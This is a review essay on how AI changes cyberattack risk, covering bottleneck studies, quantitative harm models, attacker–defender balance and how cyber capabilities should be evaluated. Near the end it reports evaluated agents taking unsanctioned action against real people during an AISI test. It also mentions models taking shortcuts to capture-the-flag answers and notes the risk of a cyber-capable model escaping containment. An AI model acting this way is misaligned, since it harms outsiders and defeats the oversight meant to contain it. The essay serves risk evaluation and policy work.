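Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* that the main risk is AI sharply reducing the time, money or expertise needed for the most demanding stages of an attack, which they call bottlenecks. Removing a bottleneck could make the whole attack worth trying, whereas speeding up a stage that already took few resources changes little.

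The researchers used more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, and records of past incidents, to choose seven representative types of attack, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks. To find the bottlenecks, they asked ten of Google's offensive security experts about 13 exceptionally damaging attacks since 2010. The experts estimated what it would cost a typical Google specialist to repeat each phase without AI. A phase counted as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

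| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck, out of 13 | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the malware or exploit | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Theft or damage | 5 | 18% |
| Exploiting the flaw | 4 | 10% |
| Delivering the attack | 4 | 8% |
| Controlling the hacked machines | 3 | 6% |
| Installing the malware | 2 | 3% |

These shares limit how much AI can save by improving one phase. If AI made preparation free and changed nothing else, a typical attack would cost 36% less, so the same budget would pay for about 1.6 times as many attacks. If reconnaissance became free too, the budget would pay for about 2.2 times as many.

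The amounts are also small by a government's standards. Preparing the malware or exploit cost about $207,000 on average. The averages for all seven phases add up to about $330,000 if the theft-or-damage figure leaves out the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign, an expensive outlier. Cost is therefore probably not the main reason such attacks are rare. It may be a better explanation for small criminal groups, which might not be able to hire a specialist of that quality.

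The researchers then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 unpublished hacking challenges that tested skills relevant to the bottlenecks. The model solved 11, including one of the 12 hardest. It did best at avoiding detection, with a 40% success rate, and worst at exploiting vulnerabilities, with 6%. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI at the time mainly helped attackers work faster and at larger scale. That was reasonable in March 2025, but the later results for Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra have made it outdated, especially on exploits.

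It is still worth asking which stage AI makes cheaper, but this study only partly answers that question. A model that solves 40% of the challenges for a skill doesn't necessarily cut the cost of using that skill by 40%, or at all. The cost estimates come from one or two people per attack. The researchers chose the 13 attacks for their severity, so the shares may not apply to ordinary phishing. The study also doesn't estimate how many more attacks lower costs would cause, which the harm formula requires.

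### Nine attacks in numbers

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the factors in the formula in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a study led by the research organisation SaferAI. They modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes per year, which gives four factors instead of three.

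They calculated the success rate by breaking each attack into steps that all have to work and multiplying the chances of success at each step. Small improvements at every step compound. In another invented example, an attack with five steps that each work half the time succeeds about 3% of the time. If AI raises each step's chance of success to 60%, the attack succeeds about 8% of the time.

The researchers first estimated each factor for a world where AI gave attackers no real help. They then showed experts a hacking task and asked what the factor would become if attackers had an AI model that could solve it. Nine cybersecurity experts did this for one of the nine attacks, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. Each made 50 estimates, discussed them with the others, and then made them again. This took too long to repeat for the other eight attacks, so the researchers had Claude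 Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds.

In seven of the nine models, attackers with the best AI of late 2025 caused more expected harm than attackers without it. Amateur phishing had the largest proportional increase. No single factor explained the increases, so the results don't identify either more attacks or better ones as AI's main effect.

The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor. The simulated experts reasoned that attackers who try more often are more likely to be caught, and that attackers lack the infrastructure for many more attacks. This is some evidence against the simplest acceleration view, in which the same criminals do more of everything. But AI could increase the number of attacks by bringing in more attackers.

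The ransomware results suggest that AI increases the risk more for weaker targets. With AI, more attackers targeted small companies and succeeded more often, while the number attacking large companies hardly rose. The results for infrastructure were mixed. More attackers targeted large facilities, particularly with future AI, but successful attacks increased less there than at small ones.

For espionage by top states and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce expected harm. The simulated experts thought current AI might mislead skilled attackers or get in their way. But part of the reduction is probably an artefact, because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the estimates for a world without AI, which removed some of the extreme losses and lowered the average.

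A more general reason to distrust the simulated experts is that, on the one attack both groups assessed, the human experts expected a much larger increase in total harm, in some cases more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions. The AI models in the study are also out of date. The best could solve about 55% of one set of hacking tasks and only 12.5% of the other.

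Better numbers wouldn't settle which view is right, because the method leaves out much of what the novel-capability view is about. It multiplies the number of attacks that happen without AI by an estimated uplift, so the result is always zero for an attack that nobody makes today, such as an amateur attacking the control systems of a uranium plant. The experts also estimated average losses, and people find it hard to include very rare, very large losses in an average. Murray and colleagues suggest modelling these separately, and point out that a decision-maker may care more about the chance of losses above some limit than about the average. They also didn't model how defenders would respond to AI, so some of the estimated increases may be too high.

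### Companies that weren't worth attacking

The harm from scams won't keep growing in proportion to the number of attempts. People who receive three times as many scam messages may become more suspicious. If tripling the attempts in the invented example halved the success rate, the scams would cost $30 million instead of $60 million, and the added harm would be $10 million. Criminals also have to collect and launder the money, which is hard to speed up.

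Difficulty cashing out limits the harm from scams much more than the harm from attacks that damage computers. In a scam, the victim loses about what the criminal gains, so a criminal who can't collect more money can't do much more harm. But someone who encrypts a hospital's files does most of the harm before anyone pays. Murphy and Stone give the example of WannaCry, the 2017 ransomware, which caused more than $4 billion in losses although victims paid the attackers only about $250,000, a ratio of roughly 16,000 to 1.

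Murphy and Stone expect AI to do the most damage to "trailing-edge" organizations, which rely on old software, patch slowly and have too few security staff. Many have avoided serious attacks because criminals had little to gain by targeting them. Manheim argues similarly in *Security Complacency Meets Frontier AI* that individuals' weak security matters much less as long as hacking is expensive and attackers have richer or easier targets.

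Suppose a small company has a 10% chance of paying a $20,000 ransom, so attacking it earns $2,000 on average. A criminal whose labour costs $5,000 per attack will leave it alone. If AI reduces that cost to $500, the company becomes worth attacking, and so do thousands of others like it. The attacks would use familiar methods, but these companies would go from facing almost no attempts to facing many, an increase that averages across all companies could hide.

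Criminals also hold back because they fear arrest. Investigators identify attackers partly from reused code, working hours and other habits, and Murphy and Stone think AI-run attacks will leave fewer of these clues. Criminals might also avoid doing too much damage so as not to provoke governments, but Murphy and Stone argue that this restraint gets harder to maintain as more people become able to attack, and that attackers can't reliably predict the damage. After the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, the alleged attackers said they hadn't meant to cause widespread shortages.

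Some large organisations are also badly defended. In 2017, the credit reporting agency Equifax failed to install an update on one old system, and Chinese state hackers stole records on about 148 million Americans. An audit years earlier had found eight problems with how the company handled updates. More attacks using familiar methods could therefore include some very damaging ones. Axios' *What a catastrophic AI cyberattack will look like*, based on interviews with seven former officials and security experts, argues that in cyberwarfare, AI could turn manageable intrusions into large crises just by scaling up existing tools.

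### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

Any of these estimates could be wrong if AI helps defenders enough. But in *A Mythos moment?*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) argue that defenders have the harder task, because they have to protect every system all the time while an attacker needs only one way in. An AI tool that makes flaws easier to find could therefore favour attackers even if both sides adopt it equally fast.

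Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a complete attack with Mythos Preview would cost $5,000–$10,000 in computing. GPT-5.5 and similar models would cost about a fifth as much, and cheaper models such as DeepSeek's as little as $50–$100. These are costs per attempt, so a low figure is no advantage if the model never succeeds. At Mythos Preview's initial rate of three successes in ten on AISI's simulated company attack, each success would cost about $17,000–$33,000. The estimates are rough, since AISI's own long simulated attacks with older Claude models and a DeepSeek model cost far less.

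Whether making flaws easier to find favours attackers may depend on how good both sides already are at finding them. Murphy and Stone cite a 2019 paper in which Garfinkel and Dafoe found that extra investment by both sides tends to help the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high. An invented case shows why. A program has 20 flaws. The attacker and defender are equally likely to find any one of them, and the attacker gets in by finding at least one that the defender has missed.

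| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 50% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 85% |
| 99% | 18% |

At first, better tools mostly help the attacker, who finds flaws that the defender still misses. Once both sides find nearly all the flaws, there is little left to attack. But developers add new flaws as they change real programs, so defenders may never reach that point, and they also have to install the fixes. If the attacker improves to finding 90% of flaws while the defender still finds 10%, the attacker almost always gets in. This is roughly what Murphy and Stone fear for trailing-edge organizations.

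Defenders have started to use the new tools. Firefox's monthly security fixes rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Researchers and companies reported almost 20 critical flaws a day across all software from April to mid-May 2026, up from 10 a day in 2022–25. Aldasoro and colleagues caution that these counts also reflect growth in the software industry and in security research. They expect firms to search too little for flaws, because a company that finds one in widely shared software pays for the search while everyone else benefits too.

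Most experts surveyed for *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Potter, Guo and colleagues, 2025) expected AI to keep helping attackers more than defenders, but by a narrowing margin. CNAS, a Washington think tank, also thinks AI may favour attackers, partly because the most capable models are getting more expensive to run (*Tipping the Scales*, 2025). That expense could matter more to defenders, who have more systems to check.

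The security technologist Bruce Schneier is more optimistic about the long run. He told Transformer that over the next ten years, developers' tools could start finding flaws automatically, so that companies fix them before releasing a product. He called the period before that "kind of scary". *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025), an essay on his website, Schneier on Security, described a tipping point as approaching. The two positions are compatible, and both fit the table. But fixing flaws in new products would do little to protect a hospital that will still be using today's software in ten years.

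### Why have the worst attacks been so rare?

ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now* points out that people have predicted a "cyber Pearl Harbor" since the early 2000s, and it has never happened. John Halstead of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) told Transformer in 2025 that damage from cyberattacks has been fairly small by global standards. Even very large attacks usually cost hundreds of millions of dollars. He also thought that attacking critical infrastructure was still too hard for AI, because it takes many different skills and a lot of independent work in unfamiliar systems.

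Halstead's argument from past damage is still a good reason not to expect a disaster in any particular year. His argument about ability is much weaker now that GPT-6 Astra has repeatedly beaten AISI's hardened range, although the range was an unmonitored research network, not a power station.

Severe attacks also require more than breaking into a network. In one of Murray and colleagues' models, a state breaks into a regional electricity company's office network, moves to the equipment that controls the power, and stays hidden until a political crisis. It then cuts off tens of thousands of customers while trying not to provoke full-scale retaliation. AI could help with much of the technical work, but the attackers would still have to keep their access undetected for months or years, and a government would have to decide that the blackout was worth the risk.

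Most governments that can black out several counties with a cyberattack have had little reason to do it outside a war. Criminals usually want to be paid, and a blackout is a poor way to make money. AI doesn't change these motives, but it could give the necessary skills to people who already want to cause destruction, such as extremists. They are few, but the novel-capability view doesn't depend on there being many.

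Some attackers may also do more damage than they intend. Global Initiative's *Democratizing cybercrime* describes how NotPetya, which Russian military hackers aimed at Ukraine, spread to more than 100 countries. People still disagree about whether the hackers had accepted the risk of it spreading or lost control. NotPetya was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, so the damage didn't depend on how many people were running the attack. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* uses worms to examine what companies' tests of AI hacking skills imply about the overall risk from cyberattacks. One attacker's worm could cause losses at thousands of organisations, so even a small increase in the number of capable attackers might matter.

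Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, warned in Transformer that there are no past data on this kind of technology, so people may feel safer than they are. But exaggerating the danger also does harm. *AI and Cyber*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that alarm about AI competes for attention with problems that already affect people. The lack of disasters so far is decent evidence that states able to cause one have chosen not to, but much weaker evidence about what others would do with the same ability.

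## Which cyber capabilities should be tested and watched first?

Evaluators most need better evidence on how much AI helps human attackers with the tasks that hold them back, and on whether the strongest models can break into a network while people are defending it. The first question matters more if AI mainly speeds up ordinary crime, and the second matters more if it creates a new kind of capability. Many tests so far have used hacking puzzles, which are a poor guide to what a phishing crew will do and only a somewhat better guide to attacks on hardened targets.

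### What each measure can detect

The first four measures in the table suit the acceleration view, and the last three suit the novel-capability view.

| Measure | What it detects | What it misses | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled trials of people with and without AI | Uplift, separate from the attacker's own skill | How real criminals differ from volunteers | Research institutes, government testers |
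| Misuse records | What attackers ask a model to do | Attackers who use another company's model or run their own | AI companies |
| Victim and loss data | Actual harm | Whether AI played a part, and unreported crime | Police, insurers, incident responders |
| Prices in criminal markets | Whether a service has become cheaper to provide | Closed groups that don't buy or sell | Forum researchers, police, security companies |
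| Zero-day discovery | Whether a model can find flaws that have no published answer | Whether an attacker could reach those flaws or profit from them | AI companies, software makers |
| Complete attacks on defended ranges | Whether a model can finish an intrusion while people try to stop it | How real companies differ from the range | Government testers, a few companies |
| Tests without human help | How much skilled labour an attacker could do without | Gains to attackers who stay involved | AI companies, government testers |

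An AI company may see that a user asked for a way into a server, but it usually can't tell whether the victim lost money. Police may know about the loss but rarely see the prompts. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) recommend a widely accessible database that links AI misuse to malicious activity.

### Trials with human attackers

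Aguirre and colleagues ran one of the few trials that directly measure how much AI helps people carry out cyberattacks, which AISI commissioned from the research organisation RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three complete attack chains, and half of them could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with a technical background, but the differences were generally too small to rule out chance.

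A trial with 40 novices who had AI and 40 who didn't could easily miss a real effect. If about half of them finished the chain, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 22 percentage points, so a real gain of 18 points could look like chance. The researchers would need about 120 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them some basic skills or the motivation to continue, rather than just speeding up every task. The AI refused requests from half of the people who had access to it, so a criminal with an unrestricted model might have gained more.

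Four weeks after publishing the trial, RAND published a re-test with very different results. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and people stepped in only when a process got stuck.

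The researchers ran the agent themselves instead of recruiting novices, so this wasn't a second trial. But a novice who could install Claude Code probably wouldn't have done much worse, and the beginner who broke into at least 14 companies used similarly simple prompts. Trials with chatbots are therefore a poor guide to what the same people could do with agents.

It is also unclear who gains most from AI. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a hacking competition in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 didn't. Experienced teams became much more productive with AI, while less skilled teams did worse. The teams that used AI may also have differed from the rest in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would provide. But it fits the forum research, in which AI mostly helped people who could already code.

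Trials are slow and expensive, so evaluators have to choose what to test. Aguirre and colleagues suggest concentrating on bottlenecks, where a small gain could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

### Checking laboratory results against crime

Crime figures can show when an impressive laboratory result matters little in practice. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) gives phishing as an example. Several studies had found that language models write effective phishing emails, but the FBI recorded no notable rise in phishing reports in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT came out. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit that counts attacks, recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web addresses. Scammers were therefore probably not limited by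 their ability to write emails.

A laboratory test can also measure the wrong thing. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite an argument by Cormac Herley that scammers deliberately write emails most people will see through, so that only the easiest victims reply. For these scammers, a more convincing email could be less effective.

The phishing figures are old, and attackers may have needed time to adopt AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, considers AI very likely to have contributed to a more recent rise in phishing and deepfakes. It cites AI's ability to do this work and reports from several sources that attackers use AI for it. This is good evidence that attackers use AI, but it doesn't show how many of the attacks would have happened anyway.

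Records of how attackers got in can help too. TechInformed reports that in Mandiant's 2024 investigations, 33% of intrusions began with an exploit, 16% with stolen credentials and 14% with phishing. If the exploit share rose sharply, it would be worth finding out why, but investigators would have to separate zero-days from n-days before counting the rise as support for the novel-capability view.

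Prices are useful because they are harder to fake than advertisements. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes criminal products marketed as "AI-enabled", but the researchers had not validated the sellers' claims. If AI saves the sellers work, competition should eventually push their prices down. Prices can also fall because buyers lose interest, so researchers would need to track sales as well.

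### What does a good puzzle score predict?

Suppose a new model solves 90% of a set of capture-the-flag puzzles. The phishing crew in the earlier example writes messages, runs servers and sells stolen passwords. The puzzles test hardly any of this work, so there is almost no reason to expect the crew to steal more because of the score. A model that scored 20% might write the messages just as well. The score would matter more if the crew used the passwords to break into companies instead of selling them.

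An attack on a hardened network requires many of the skills that the puzzles test. Suppose the attack has ten steps, each as hard as an average puzzle, and the model's chance of success at one step doesn't depend on the others.

| Conditions | Chance of completing all ten steps |
|---|---|
| One attempt at each step | 35% |
| A second attempt at any failed step, equally likely to work | 90% |
| One attempt at each step, with a 10% chance each time that a defender notices and ends the attack | 12% |

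Models with the same puzzle score could therefore succeed at attacks anywhere from rarely to fairly reliably. Their success depends on whether they can recover from mistakes and whether anyone is watching, and most puzzles test neither.

The steps of a real attack would probably be harder than competition puzzles. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, one AI system finished in the top 3% of a high-school-level competition but couldn't solve any challenges in a professional one. Success at finding flaws in source code also doesn't reliably carry over to targets whose code the attacker can't see.

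Some high scores come partly from shortcuts, such as finding an exposed answer or looking up someone else's solution. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) compares several sets of puzzles using the median results of six models. The models retrieved the hidden text in 87% of runs on a set from the training company Hack The Box and 79% on another set, InterCode. Of these solutions, 81% were genuine on Hack The Box and 64% on InterCode. When only genuine solutions are counted, the gap between the two sets grows from 8 percentage points to about 20.

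*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) presents an agent that solved 91–94% of the challenges across several competitions, but cautions that it may not work as well in practice. Researchers who optimise for puzzle scores may build agents that are good mainly at puzzles. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) calls such tests "invaluable" for judging whether a model can create attacks that a skilled human would recognise as effective. They may well be useful for that, but an effective attack method is only one part of a successful intrusion.

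A low score on an easy test can be more informative than a high one. In HonestCyberEval, testers plant a flaw and give the model the code that contains it. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) points out that this is unrealistically easy, but that it is cheap and a failure is still informative. Testers could start with a test like this and run a realistic one only if the model passes. But they would have to give the model good tools first, because outsiders have sometimes got much better performance from a model than its developer did before release.

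### Testing the strongest models

The best zero-day tests use flaws whose solutions the model can't have seen in training. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) uses flaws that reportedly had no public solution. It measures attack and repair separately, which is useful because a model that repaired flaws as well as it exploited them would be much less worrying.

Sperisen and colleagues want complete attacks tested on ranges with defenders who can detect an intruder and respond. The strongest models already beat undefended ranges, including AISI's hardest, so a perfect score on another one would add little information. Defended ranges cost much more, and the result depends on how good the defenders are. Testers could partly correct for the defenders' skill by having the same defenders also face a skilled human team.

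Testing what agents can do without human help can itself be dangerous. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers during a routine evaluation. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI had given them access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters to see what they could do. Testers want realistic conditions, but here those conditions exposed outsiders to the agents.

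The results of all these tests can't be combined into one score. The review *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) warns that the tests measure different things and don't estimate how likely a real incident is.

### What officials and experts advise

The National Academies experts found no accepted framework for measuring these abilities. They expect AI to favour attackers in the near term because they think attackers' work is easier to speed up than defenders'. Their consultation deliberately makes no formal recommendations, but Galvin (2026), in *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, quotes co-author Paul England as saying that the main task was to shorten the period before AI starts to favour defenders. If he is right, evaluators should also measure how quickly defenders are improving.

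Other experts broadly agree about the near term. In a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, 57% said AI was helping attackers more, although more than eight in ten thought it would very likely improve every kind of defence they were asked about. The institute also warns, according to Cybersecurity Dive, that unless the government has its own benchmarks, it has to take claims about AI's abilities "on faith rather than measurement".

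British officials put finding and exploiting flaws first. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* predicted in 2025 that this would be AI's most significant contribution to cyber attacks. The NCSC also considered fully automated advanced attacks unlikely by 2027 and expected that skilled people would still be needed. The first prediction has held up well, but GPT-6 Astra's results on AISI's range make the second less certain, though those results came from a laboratory.

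*AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* (Paganini, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, warned organisations to prepare for a wave of urgent updates as AI exposes hidden flaws. Martin reports in The Record that Britain faces nationally significant attacks several times a week, most of them driven by hostile states, which is a good reason for British evaluators to consider states as well as criminals.

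Hughes and colleagues, including researchers at Cambridge, advise studying cybercrime as a collection of small businesses. They argue that the real threats from cybercrime are quite different from scenarios in which AI takes over critical infrastructure. An evaluator following their approach would ask whether a tool makes a criminal business cheaper to run or easier to expand, and would pay more attention to harassment and fraud. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also want tests to include costs and realistic attacker behaviour. This advice suits commodity crime well, but is less suited to government hackers or closed ransomware groups.

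RAND's researchers want regulators to require AI developers to report how much their models help attackers. These reports would be especially useful for monitoring phishing, because most developers' capability thresholds don't cover that kind of crime.

### Should cyber rank below other AI risks?

The best argument for ranking cyber lower is that much of AI's known effect is to increase crimes that societies already deal with. Banks can block payments, companies can restore backups and software makers can fix flaws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI had mainly accelerated or scaled existing attack methods. Defenders get the same technology. TechInformed reports that in a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, AI systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and fixed 43.

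If money for testing is limited, it seems reasonable to spend it first on risks like biological weapons. A new disease can't be patched the way software can, and an outbreak could kill far more people than most cyberattacks. The international experts cite a study in which an AI model beat 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology experiments. In another, models without safeguards gave substantial help with harmless tasks chosen to resemble steps in acquiring a biological weapon.

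Researchers have also misjudged technical threats before. Lukošiūtė and Swanda counted more than 7,700 papers citing an influential study in connection with images altered to fool AI models, but found a striking lack of cases of criminals using the technique to cause harm.

The strongest reply is that this argument is based on the typical cyberattack, while the other risks are on the list because of their worst cases. A rare attack through widely shared software could do more harm than years of extra phishing, and the record of ordinary crime is weak evidence of how likely such an attack is. An attacker with a capable AI agent may also need little more than a computer and a target, while someone who wants to make a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skills.

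Cyber abilities can also make other AI risks worse. A model that can break into computers might escape the systems meant to contain it, a risk recognised in OpenAI's framework, or help someone steal another dangerous model. Rankings can go out of date quickly. In RAND's tests, a 2026 agent took less than an hour to finish challenges that almost nobody could finish with a 2025 chatbot.

The argument for ranking cyber lower is convincing for phishing, routine fraud and rented ransomware. These deserve steady monitoring, and people can usually respond as the harm grows. The argument is much less convincing for models that can break into hardened targets without help, because the first serious attack might do its damage before anyone could measure a trend. Ranking these two dangers separately would make more sense than giving cyber a single place on the list.
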